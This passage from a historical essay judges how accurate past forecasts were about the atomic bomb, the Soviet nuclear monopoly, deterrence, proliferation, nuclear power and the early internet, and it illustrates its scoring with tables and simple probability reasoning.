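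This prediction, the core of what strategists later called deterrence, applies to any two hostile states, whoever leads them. It fits the decades after 1949 much better than the war Frisch and Peierls were living through, in which Germany never came close to a bomb and the United States used its own on a country that could not retaliate in kind.

They also warned that wind could carry radioactive material and kill people several miles away. The danger turned out to depend on the height of the explosion. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, told the US Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that Hiroshima had no lingering radioactivity because the bomb had burst high in the air. He conceded that a burst near the ground would have left an area unsafe for months. In 1954 an American test near ground level gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing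 boat more than eighty miles away.

Frisch and Peierls also urged secrecy, because a rumour might lead a German scientist to the same idea. A year later Peierls hired another refugee, Klaus Fuchs, who later gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

### Bohr's proposal to approach Stalin

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr did not think a bomb was close when he left the United States in 1939. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled this in lectures printed in The New York Review of Books. Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and was astonished to learn what the Americans were building. His first serious question at Los Alamos was whether the bomb was "really big enough". He hoped it might be terrible enough to change how nations dealt with one another.

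Bohr set out his reasoning in a memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, which is excerpted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950). He argued that the weapon would completely change warfare and that the American lead would not last. Without an agreement on control, "any temporary advantage, however great" might matter less than the permanent danger. Control would require inspection, which would require countries to be far more open with one another. He wanted Roosevelt to raise this with Stalin before the bomb was ready, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies. In March 1945 he added that a later approach might look like coercion, which no great nation would accept.

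Roosevelt seemed encouraging when he met Bohr in August 1944, but Churchill had already given Bohr a hostile hearing. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) records the two leaders' decision in September to reject "the suggestion that the world should be informed" and order enquiries into Bohr's activities. Bohr had suggested a private talk with Stalin, and Oppenheimer pointed out that he had never suggested telling the world.

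Bohr correctly predicted that the alliance would break down and an arms race would follow. His warning about a late approach also looks sound, since the Soviet Union rejected the control plan the Americans proposed in 1946, after they had used the bomb. His belief that an early offer would "be welcomed" can't be tested, because nobody made one. I doubt such an offer would have worked. Soviet spies had already reported on the project, so it would have revealed less than Bohr supposed, and Bohr himself knew that openness was out of character for Stalin's government.

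### The Chicago reports

Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had built the first nuclear reactor, produced two forecasts. The metallurgist Zay Jeffries chaired the committee that wrote "Prospectus on Nucleonics", usually called the Jeffries Report, in November 1944. "Nucleonics" was their word for nuclear science and industry, modeled on "electronics". In *Nucleonics*, Eilbert (2025) shows how much of the report concerned research and business rather than war.

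The committee expected science and technology to help each other "on a more spectacular scale than ever before", as they had in the electrical industry. It predicted that universities and special laboratories would do research, the government would pay for military work, and an independent industry would develop. The laboratories soon appeared, partly because the forecasters wanted them, and the committee's own laboratory became Argonne National Laboratory in 1946. The industry took longer because American law did not let private companies own reactors until 1954.

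The committee warned that if the United States relied on arms alone, it could be sure only of destroying an attacker's cities the day after losing its own. Fear of retaliation might deter an attacker, but the committee thought stockpiled weapons go off sooner or later. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the forecast set no date, so it cannot be proved wrong.

The Franck Report (1945) took the argument about war much further. The physicist James Franck chaired its committee, which included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The committee finished the report eight weeks before Hiroshima was bombed.

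Franck's committee considered how the United States might stay safe without an agreement. It argued that secrecy would fail because British, French and Soviet physicists already knew the basic science. Buying up uranium would also fail, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and almost certainly had uranium of its own. Building more bombs than anyone else would not prevent a surprise attack and might even tempt a weaker rival to strike first.

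The remaining option was to spread out the cities. The committee estimated that an attacker with ten tons of nuclear explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles, and that destroying a hundred well-chosen areas of five square miles each would be enough to cripple the country. But the United States covered about three million square miles, so in principle it could scatter its people and factories until no 500 square miles were worth attacking. The committee admitted that the difficulties were "staggering".

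The Franck Report predicted that within ten years a bomb weighing under a ton could destroy more than ten square miles, compared with about three for the first bombs. This was a fair estimate. The Mark 7, which American forces received in 1952, weighed less than a ton, and its most powerful version released about three times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb. The area of blast damage grows with roughly the two-thirds power of the energy, so that version could destroy about six square miles.

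The hydrogen bomb, first tested that same year, was far more powerful than forecast. By the same rule, the test explosion could have destroyed nearly 200 square miles, so three of that size would have covered the committee's 500. Scattering the cities made little sense after that, though the committee had warned that dispersal would help only while bombs were scarce and uranium was the only material for them.

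### How long the monopoly would last

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American officials and scientists had been guessing at the date for five years.

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, told his deputy James Conant in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he was alarmed to find Roosevelt settling post-war atomic policy with Churchill without expert advice. Five days later Bush and Conant advised Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that any nation with good scientific and technical resources could reach America's present position in three or four years. In April 1945 Stimson told Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that no other nation could do so for some years, but that the monopoly would almost certainly not last.

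Franck's committee thought rivals might need three or four years from the first demonstration of the bomb to overcome the American lead. Stimson's advisers on the Interim Committee met industrialists on 1 June and put the lead in production plants at three to ten years, according to Atomic Archive. Groves told the senators in November that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, or five to seven with a great deal of foreign help. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, scoffed at Groves's estimate and predicted three years, according to Time's *World War III Preview*. Time gave Groves's range as "20 to 60" years rather than 15 to 20.

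| Forecaster | Date | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Date right within a factor of two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 to 4 years | 4.9 years | Yes |
| Interim Committee | June 1945 | 3 to 10 years | 4.2 years | Yes |
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | 3 to 4 years from first use | 4.1 years | Yes |
| Groves, for a country working alone | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 3.8 years | No |
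| Groves, for a country with foreign help | November 1945 | 5 to 7 years | 3.8 years | Yes |
| Langmuir | 1946 | 3 years | About 3.5 years | Yes |

Groves agreed with the scientists about the basic science, which he thought other countries could catch up on in about two years, but he disagreed about industry. The plutonium works at Hanford had used more than 10,000 subcontractors, and he thought at least half of them had needed special know-how, some of which took American firms over 18 months to acquire. He even suggested that catching up might take 40 or 50 years, because people who knew some of these countries doubted that anyone there would dare to make the necessary mistakes.

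His own testimony contained a reason to doubt this. When asked how long he would need to start again with experience but no plants, Groves said about two years. The first effort had taken nearly three, even though the Americans had not known which methods would work and had pursued several at once. A rival who knew what had worked could skip much of that work, and the American government had published an outline of the methods in August 1945.

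Groves was also wrong about the Soviet Union's access to uranium and its effort to build a bomb. He believed that the Americans had near-total control of the world's uranium ore. The Soviet Union took more than a hundred tons of uranium oxide from Germany in 1945, then mined more uranium in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, whose deposits Franck's committee had mentioned. Groves told the senators that he knew of no country pursuing a bomb with anything like American vigour, but Stalin had set up a special committee to build one two weeks after Hiroshima.

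In Groves's defence, the Soviet Union had help from Fuchs and other spies, who supplied designs, and from German specialists, who helped to process uranium. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved one or two years. Without it, the Soviet bomb might have come in 1951, still much closer to the scientists' predictions than to Groves's.

The scientists also disagreed. Senior officials heard in October 1945 that scientists expected the secret to last five to fifteen years, according to minutes published by the US State Department. More information did not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

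Groves was much better at forecasting work that he controlled. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, written in April 1945, he expected the first uranium bomb around 1 August. His staff could have had it ready on 31 July. Similarly, the telephone's builders had forecast their own networks well but other people's behaviour less well.

### Why nobody agreed to control the bomb

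Franck's committee wanted the United States to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and offer to renounce it if others accepted controls. The simplest control would ration uranium ore, so that no country had enough to make explosives. Another would let countries use as much uranium as they liked but track every pound.

The committee also argued that if no agreement was possible, it might be better to keep the bomb hidden, because an early explosion would only start the arms race sooner. It admitted two sound objections, that rivals might already know about the bomb and that delay could deepen their mistrust.

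*Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) proposed that the government tell Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and invite suggestions for cooperation. At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

According to Franck's committee, only a lack of mutual trust prevented agreement. That was largely true, but nobody knew how to create that trust, so predicting the arms race was much easier than preventing it. Fear gave each government a reason to build bombs whatever the others did, and disarmament was safe only if the others kept their word.

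Groves's timetable was the least accurate, but he best explained why control would be hard. Inspectors would have to "nose into everyone's business throughout the world", including factories with ordinary trade secrets. The same plants could produce material for power or for bombs. He also doubted that Americans would start a war because a country had kept an inspector out of a city by claiming there was smallpox there.

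### Forecasts by a few insiders

These forecasters were few, expert and close to the work, which gave them an advantage in judging what the bomb could do. Their success there is little guide to how well others could have done. But the political reasoning needed much less expertise. Anyone who knew that one bomb could destroy a city, and that other countries could build it, could have foreseen an arms race.

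Working on the bomb did not guarantee a good forecast, as Groves showed. The physicists made the opposite mistake and greatly overestimated Germany's progress. Einstein later said he would never have "lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

Very few people were in a position to write about the politics of the bomb before August 1945, so the several good forecasts are less likely to have been luck than the good forecasts about the car. But they were not independent, because Franck sat on both Chicago committees and was an old friend of Bohr's.

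Hindsight selection may also have helped make these documents famous. Eilbert describes how Alice Kimball Smith, a historian who had edited the atomic scientists' journal, annotated Franck's papers in the university archive. In her 1965 history she reprinted the Franck Report in full but left out three of the Jeffries Report's seven sections. The archivists gave most attention to the papers researchers requested, which made those papers easier to use again. Nobody would have looked after an official's 1944 memorandum predicting that the bomb would change very little.

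## Nuclear war, proliferation and atomic power as forecast after 1945

After Hiroshima, it was clear that atomic bombs worked, and anyone could write about them. Novelists, economists, airmen and presidents forecast whether nuclear war would come, how many countries would build bombs, and what atomic energy would do for people in peacetime. They had much the same facts but disagreed sharply.

### Orwell and the price of the bomb

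In *You and the Atom Bomb*, a newspaper column of 19 October 1945, the novelist George Orwell complained that hardly anyone was asking how difficult the bomb was to make. He thought simple, cheap weapons gave ordinary people a chance, while complex ones made the strong stronger. Almost any country could make muskets, which helped the American and French revolutions succeed. Tanks and bombers needed heavy industry, so they favoured large states.

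Orwell inferred from President Truman's remarks that only three or four countries could afford to make atomic bombs, and so expected "two or three monstrous super-states" to divide the world. He thought that since none could conquer the others, they would probably tacitly agree never to use the bomb on one another, and would threaten only people who could not retaliate. He called the result a permanent "cold war" and a "peace that is no peace".

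Orwell's forecast of relations between the great powers was excellent. In 1945 he imagined the superpowers tacitly agreeing never to use their weapons, and he had a reason for expecting it. The historian John Lewis Gaddis has written that no American official could imagine such an agreement in 1950.

Orwell was wrong to fear that the bomb would rob subject peoples of all power to revolt. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 127 in 1970, mainly because colonies became independent, and Vietnamese and Afghan guerrillas outlasted nuclear superpowers. Orwell's own rule helps to explain this, because rifles stayed cheap and the bomb was a poor weapon against people who had them. In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller (2010) quotes an American study from the Vietnam War which found nuclear weapons of little use against small groups moving under trees.

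Orwell also thought that only slow changes in population could upset the balance. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that, like everyone else in 1945, he did not foresee what would happen if a super-state collapsed. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in four countries.

### Would anyone strike first?

Bernard Brodie, a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale, switched from studying sea power to studying the bomb within days of reading about Hiroshima, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*. Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. He argued that an attacker hit in return would suffer far more damage than Germany had in World War II, even if the attacker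 won.

Brodie argued that a good chance of retaliation, or even the belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack, and that it would matter little which side had more bombs. He concluded that the main purpose of armed forces must change from winning wars to averting them.

Frisch and Peierls had suggested a counter-threat in 1940, but Brodie worked out what it would require. He did not think that horror of the bomb alone would prevent war. He pointed out that people had probably never hated war more than in the 1930s, yet war came because irresponsible dictators thought they could attack without heavy losses. He therefore forecast peace only if each country could hit back after a surprise attack.

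The economist Jacob Viner made a similar case in *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations* (1946, reprinted 2024). He asked what a country would gain by destroying another's cities at nine in the morning if its own were gone by noon. Viner expected countries to scatter their bombs so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. He also thought that a small country able to make bombs would again be "more than a cipher", as quoted on a Stanford University slide about the paper. North Korea, whose leader has held summits with an American president, is some evidence for this, but few small countries have tried to build bombs.

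William Borden, a young bomber pilot, used the same facts to argue that war was coming. In *There Will Be No Time* (1946), he wrote that cities and industries no longer mattered as targets, and that whoever destroyed the other side's forces and stockpiles would win. According to Kirkus Reviews (1946), he warned that a dictatorship would start an atomic war against the United States if the disorder of the time continued.

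Brodie and Borden disagreed mainly about how much would survive a first strike. An attacker who destroyed 95 per cent of the enemy's weapons would leave one bomb out of 20, a risk a reckless leader might accept, but 50 missiles out of 1,000, enough to destroy 50 cities. Borden's fear of a first strike was reasonable while arsenals were small and bombers stood in the open. By the late 1960s both superpowers had missiles in concrete silos and in submarines, and a first strike no longer made sense.

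Borden foresaw how military planners would think, since both sides aimed many of their weapons at the other's weapons, but Brodie was right about what leaders would do. Krepon (2014), in *Brodie at the Beginning*, admits that Brodie made some wrong predictions but thinks nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future. He quotes Brodie's warning that the bomb might deter attacks on great powers "without preventing the political crises out of which wars generally develop". This warning describes the crises over Berlin and Cuba well.

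A critique published by the Hoover Institution objects that Brodie and his co-authors based a permanent doctrine on the destruction of two flimsy cities, even though a bomb of that size may do little damage to a hardened target. The complaint about their reasoning is fair, but hardening helped Brodie's forecast come true, because missiles in silos were more likely to survive and retaliate.

The argument for deterrence was a poor guide to how many bombs governments would build. Time's *Atomic Age* argued that 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000, so a larger stockpile would be meaningless. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 of them.

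Mueller accepts that Brodie was right about the outcome but rejects his reason. In *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Mueller, 2018), he argues that the Second World War had already taught leaders not to start another, and that Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism by revolution and never seriously planned to invade Western Europe. If so, peace would have lasted without the bomb. Brodie's remark about the 1930s is a good reply, since the memory of the First World War had not prevented the Second. Brodie predicted the outcome correctly, but his reason is only probably right, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons.

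### Snow's certainty

Many people after 1945 thought a third world war was inevitable. Mueller describes a popular belief that it would come about twenty years after the second, because about twenty years had separated the first two. In 1945 the American diplomat Joseph Grew called a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". Around 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn believed that, unless people thought harder about strategy, a cataclysm would probably come before 2000 and perhaps even before 1965.

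The British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow gave the clearest forecast, in a speech to American scientists in December 1960. He said that if the superpowers failed to restrict their weapons and the arms race sped up, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some bombs would go off "within, at the most, ten years". He called this a certainty, arguing that with enough weapons in enough hands, accident, folly or madness would eventually set one off.

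Snow's condition was only partly met. The superpowers agreed in 1963 to stop testing above ground, and China was the only new country to test a bomb within the six years he had given. But the arms race did accelerate, and the Soviet stockpile grew about sevenfold during the 1960s. The forecast should count as a failure, though an accident nearly made it come true. In January 1961, four weeks after the speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had stopped one of them from exploding.

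His argument was sound except for the date. A small risk that people run often enough will almost certainly lead to disaster, but whether that takes ten years or a thousand depends on the yearly risk, which Snow had not estimated. In an address at Dartmouth College earlier that year, printed in *Honorary Degree Assembly* (Snow, 1960), he had urged scientists to give an upper and a lower limit for any danger and never to exaggerate, even to warn people, and he should have followed that advice himself.

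### Scoring a probability from one history

The absence of nuclear war refutes forecasters who said it was certain by a date now past, but it is much weaker evidence against those who said the risk was too high. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through all 81 years would have been 0.99^81, or about 44 per cent.

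| Yearly risk of use | Chance of 10 years without use | Chance of 81 years without use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 92% |
| 1% | 90% | 44% |
| 3% | 74% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.02% |

Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent a year should not be surprised by 81 quiet years. At 3 per cent, such a run would have been lucky but far from impossible, and at 10 per cent it would have been extremely unlikely. If Snow's "certainty" meant 99 per cent, he was giving a quiet decade a one in a hundred chance.

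The record can still change estimates of the risk. Suppose somebody in 1945 thought the yearly risk of nuclear war was either 1 per cent or 3 per cent, and that both were equally likely. The absence of nuclear war since then is about five times as probable at the lower risk, so by 2026 that person should be about 84 per cent confident in it. But the record gives little help in choosing between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, even though the chance of nuclear war over the next century would be 63 per cent at the higher figure and 10 per cent at the lower.

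The actual risk of war varied from year to year, and most of it may have come in a few crises. Three crises, each with a one-in-five chance of war, would have left a 51 per cent chance of peace. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported that the president put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. Kennedy may have been right, since peace was at least as likely as war even at those odds. A war that killed everyone would also leave nobody to estimate the risk, so anyone making the estimate will look back on a history without such a war, however high the risk was.

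### Near misses

Near misses are better evidence of how likely nuclear war was than the fact that it never happened. During the Cuban crisis of October 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane, probably without authorisation from Moscow, and another American plane strayed over the Soviet Union. By one crew member's account, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo while American ships were dropping warning charges, and a fellow officer talked him out of it. In 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had run a training exercise on them. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm although he wasn't sure it was one.

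The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, replying to Mueller in Foreign Affairs, argued that there had been enough of these episodes to make relying on nuclear weapons a game of Russian roulette. Deterrence theorists such as Kenneth Waltz answer that fear of retaliation makes leaders careful. Petrov's explanation partly supports them, because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Mueller adds that large wars do not seem to begin by accident, citing the historian Evan Luard, who surveyed wars since 1400 and found none that began without anyone intending it.

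Luard's survey is reassuring about accidents that give leaders weeks to think, but less so about missiles that arrive in half an hour, because hardly any of the wars he studied involved such a short deadline. The safeguards worked every time, but in 1962 and 1983 they seem to have depended partly on who was on duty.

### Fifteen or twenty-five nuclear powers

In the late 1950s American intelligence analysts thought there might be 16 nuclear-armed states by 1968, according to Mueller. During his 1960 election campaign, Kennedy expected even faster proliferation. In March 1963, after the Defense Department gave him a list of 20 potential nuclear countries, he said he was "haunted" by the thought of a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers.

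| Forecast | Number forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy in 1960, for 1964 | 10 to 20 | 5 |
| US intelligence in the late 1950s, for 1968 | 16 | 6, counting Israel |
| Kennedy in 1963, for 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| Kennedy in 1963, for 1975 | 15 to 20 | 7, counting India's test of 1974 |

Kennedy's figure for 1970 was within a factor of two of the actual number, but most of the others overshot by more. His 1960 forecast was also ambiguous, because countries with "a nuclear capacity" could include those that were able to build a bomb but had not done so. In 2026 there were nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

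Forecasters mostly assumed that countries able to build nuclear weapons would do so. The British politician Denis Healey said that no country able to make atomic weapons had resisted the temptation. His colleague Fred Mulley thought that Britain's reasons for having a bomb applied just as well to France and the rest of NATO. The Defense Department's list included Canada, Norway, Switzerland and Australia. Mueller found that only a few of the 20 countries ever sought a bomb and only China, Israel and India got one. By that count, the list also left out Pakistan and North Korea, which did get one.

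The ability to build a bomb was a poor guide to who would build one, because most of these countries had good reasons not to. The United States had promised to defend West Germany, Japan and many others, and an ally that built its own bomb might lose that protection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without bombs agreed not to build any and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the existing nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The treaty also made restraint easier, because each country could check that its neighbours were complying. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

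Domestic politics also affected whether countries pursued the bomb. Sweden had the skills to build one and did much of the research, but the governing Social Democrats were divided, their women's federation campaigned against it, and the government gave up the idea in the 1960s. Argentina and Brazil ended their rival programmes after civilian governments replaced military ones. A forecaster who assumed that each country acted as a unit and cared only about its security would have missed these domestic influences.

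Some forecasters did better at the time. In 1964 the political scientist Richard Rosecrance argued that countries might lose interest in nuclear weapons once they calculated the cost. In 1967 Mueller suggested that the number of nuclear states might already be close to its limit. He was a little too hopeful, since four more countries built bombs after Israel and only one of them, South Africa, gave them up, but he was much closer than the official forecasts. Mueller's later book argues that nuclear fears are excessive, and he chose many of its examples of failed alarm to support that argument, so they can't show how often forecasts in general failed.

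### Whether the warnings defeated themselves

Kennedy prefaced his forecast for the 1970s with "unless we are successful". He was seeking support for a nuclear test ban treaty, and the superpowers and Britain signed a partial ban that August. After China tested a bomb in 1964, a committee appointed by President Johnson warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return" on proliferation. American diplomats then worked for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1970s American officials pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work on bombs. If fear of 25 nuclear powers led to these efforts, and the efforts kept the number down, then the warning helped prevent what it predicted.

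That is probably part of the explanation, but not the largest part. Many of the listed countries never tried to build a bomb, so nobody had to stop them. NATO dated from 1949 and the American alliance with Japan from 1951, so the analysts could have taken both into account in their forecasts. Sweden decided against a bomb largely for its own reasons. The warnings may deserve credit for the treaty and for stopping a few countries that came close to building a bomb, but the forecasts would have been too high even if nobody had listened.

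The alarm about China is easier to judge because China did get the bomb. Kennedy expected China to dominate South East Asia once that happened. John McCone, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, warned that nuclear war would be "almost inevitable" without a much stronger Western alliance. Robert Johnson of the State Department disagreed. He reasoned that China wanted the bomb to deter an attack on its own territory, would be very unlikely to use it first, and would keep avoiding rash military action. Johnson was right. He based his forecast on what China stood to lose instead of relying heavily on how its leaders talked, as the alarming forecasts did.

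Forecasters also predicted that each country that built a bomb would lead several others to build their own. Bombs did spread this way, but much more slowly and to far fewer countries than they expected. India built a bomb partly because China had one, and Pakistan built one because India had, but 34 years passed between China's first test and Pakistan's. No Arab country has built one since Israel did.

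### Experts tested over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) tested expert foresight on proliferation more systematically in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers then scored the answers against events up to 2022. Because they had collected the forecasts in advance, the results do not depend on which ones people remembered.

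National borders and the list of countries with nuclear weapons change slowly, which gives forecasters a better chance of being right but also makes it easy to appear skilled. If 3 countries out of 60 get the bomb in 25 years, someone who knows nothing and answers "no" every time is right about 57 of them, or 95 per cent. Comparing specialists with generalists helps show whether expertise improves forecasts, because both groups can see that change is rare.

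Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting proliferation but not border changes. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where expertise gave no advantage. Specialists probably did better on proliferation because a bomb programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, which they know how to watch for. Borders can stay the same for decades and then change suddenly, as they did when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up soon after the 1988 forecasts.

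Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that the specialists' lead on proliferation would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war by then. So few countries built bombs in those years that one or two different decisions could have changed the result. The specialists of 1988 also had an advantage over Kennedy's advisers because they had seen 25 more years in which most countries that could build a bomb chose not to.

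### Power too cheap to meter

The most famous failed forecast of the period was about peaceful atomic energy. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a dinner of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same speech he said he expected people to live much longer and to know famine only as history. Some of his defenders think he meant power from fusion, the process that powers the sun, which the commission was researching in secret. He did not say so, and nobody has yet sold cheap fusion power.

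The example of hydroelectric power should have made Strauss cautious. Dams use no fuel, but their customers still had meters in 1954 because they were paying for the dam, turbines, wires and staff. A reactor replaces coal with a small amount of uranium, but it still needs turbines, wires and staff, and the reactor itself is expensive.

*Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (1950), by the economists Sam Schurr and Jacob Marschak, examined how much cheaper power would change individual industries, from aluminium and cement to railways. It predicted a modest overall effect because fuel was only a small part of most costs. Suppose fuel accounts for a third of the price of electricity, and electricity for 3 per cent of a manufacturer's costs. If the fuel became free and nothing else changed, the manufacturer would save 1 per cent. An aluminium smelter would save much more, but few businesses spend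 so large a share of their budget on electricity.

In 2024 reactors supplied about 9 per cent of the world's electricity. In the early 1970s American officials expected the United States to have about a thousand reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Two reactors finished in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. France is a better test of Schurr and Marschak's argument, because reactors have supplied about two-thirds or more of its electricity in most years since the late 1980s. French households still pay for electricity by the amount they use, and the French economy did not grow much faster than its neighbours'.

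The same reasoning would have failed badly for electric motors in 1890, because their main benefit turned out to be better factory layouts rather than cheaper power. Atomic power offered grid customers no similar benefit. The current came through the same wires and drove the same motors, so a factory could notice almost nothing except a change in price.

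## The internet

Computer networks let people use existing telephone lines in new ways, so forecasters had to guess what people would want from services that nobody had yet used. One of the earliest forecasts appeared in 1968, a year before the US Defense Department switched on the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet.

### Communities of common interest

Joseph Licklider, a psychologist, and Robert Taylor each ran the Defense Department office that paid for this network. In *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), they predicted that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. They had just attended a project meeting organised by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, where people sat around six screens and called up one another's files as they talked. The meeting took two days, and they thought it would normally have taken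 a week.

They argued that people understand one another when they can all see and change the same outline or diagram. People on a conference call have nothing to point at, and they suspected this mattered more than not seeing faces. Later research partly supports them. Elton's *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* (1991) reports laboratory studies which found that video added much less to a business meeting than companies had assumed. But Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav found in 2022 that pairs who met by video had fewer creative ideas than pairs in the same room, though they were no worse at choosing the best one.

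Licklider and Taylor expected online communities "not of common location, but of common interest", because only a few people can help with any hard problem and those people rarely live in the same town. They were right about the communities, which formed around interests from programming to rare diseases. They also thought that life would be happier for people who chose their company by shared interests instead of "accidents of proximity". That prediction is harder to judge. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found that they became slightly happier on average, but Facebook mostly connects people who already know each other, so the study is an imperfect test of the prediction.

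They forecast costs carefully. They estimated $16 an hour for someone who spent a quarter of the working week on the system, about the same as an hour's work on a day trip from Boston to Washington, including fares and travel time. The costs of computing and storage had been halving at least every two years, so six more years would cut a $5 processing charge to about 63 cents. They worried that the cost of sending data was falling much more slowly, and high hourly charges did put people off online services in the 1980s.

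Licklider and Taylor also expected people to make few purely business trips, but by 2019 companies worldwide were spending about $1.4 trillion a year on business travel. Elton identifies the same mistake in later forecasts of video conferencing. Forecasters counted the trips people already made and asked how many a video link could replace. But much of the value of video conferencing came from meetings that would otherwise have happened late, without a key person, or not at all.

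"The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968) predicted that the network's effect on society would depend mainly on whether being online was "a privilege or a right". If only a favoured few had access, the network might widen the gap in intellectual opportunity. This was a reasonable worry. In August 2000, 78 per cent of American households with incomes of at least $75,000 had internet access, compared with 13 per cent of those with incomes below $15,000. About 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025.

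The article ends with a joke about programmers, that unemployment will disappear forever because everyone in the world will be busy debugging the network's software. It shouldn't count as a failed prediction.

### Simon's rabbits and Baran's thirty services

In 1971 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, foresaw that more computing would worsen a shortage of attention. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the start of his illustration, in which his neighbours buy their daughter rabbits, the rabbits breed, and lettuce becomes scarce. Information consumes attention in the same way, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In the full passage, reprinted in Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention* (2015), Simon adds that people will then need to divide their attention efficiently among too many sources.

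Simon's prediction was purely structural. Machines can copy a message a million times at almost no cost, but a reader has only 24 hours in a day, so Simon did not need to know whether the messages would arrive on paper, by telephone or on a screen.

Simon's remedy has fared less well than his diagnosis. He thought that a computer would save attention only if it took in more information than it gave out, as a spam filter or a good search engine does. But he was writing about organisations, whose managers benefit from having less to read. A company funded by advertising earns more when people keep looking, so it has a reason to show them more.

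The engineer Paul Baran, who had helped invent the method by which the ARPANET sent data, tried to forecast online services. According to IFTF's *Forecasting the Internet*, he brought the project to the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group he had co-founded, with a Defense Department grant. CircleID's *IFTF Tribute to Paul Baran* (2011) credits his 1971 report with foreseeing online shopping, news and banking. Baran had surveyed the likely market for thirty such services in 1970, and in *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975) he expected the industry to start in 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year. He was right about what people would eventually buy, but few American homes used any such service in the 1980s, and many of those that did mainly wanted to exchange messages.

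### The home of 1998

The same institute published a much larger forecast in 1982, *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*, by John Tydeman and colleagues. Teletext sent pages of text one way with a television signal, while videotex worked in both directions over a telephone line or cable. The study cost the National Science Foundation $226,000, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex interest remains high* (1982). The researchers examined existing systems in America and abroad, forecast how the technology and its uses would develop, analysed the policy problems, and described life in an American home in 1998.

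The New York Times reported that the study expected 40 per cent of American households to have two-way videotex by the end of the century. In August 2000, 41.5 per cent had internet access. The figures are remarkably close, given that the ARPANET had fewer than 300 host computers in 1982, according to Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world*.

The institute was also partly lucky. The web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented in 1989, brought people online after videotex had failed to. Carey (1991), in *The Market for New Residential Services*, reports that companies in the early 1980s forecast between 4 and 25 million American videotex households by 1990, when there were about one million. The institute made similar mistakes about the near future. It thought close to 40 per cent of households could be using teletext by the early 1990s, but American teletext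 had almost vanished by then. It also forecast that homes with two-way cable would rise from 60,000 in 1981 to 10 million by 1990, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982). American cable companies did not reach ten million internet customers until 2002.

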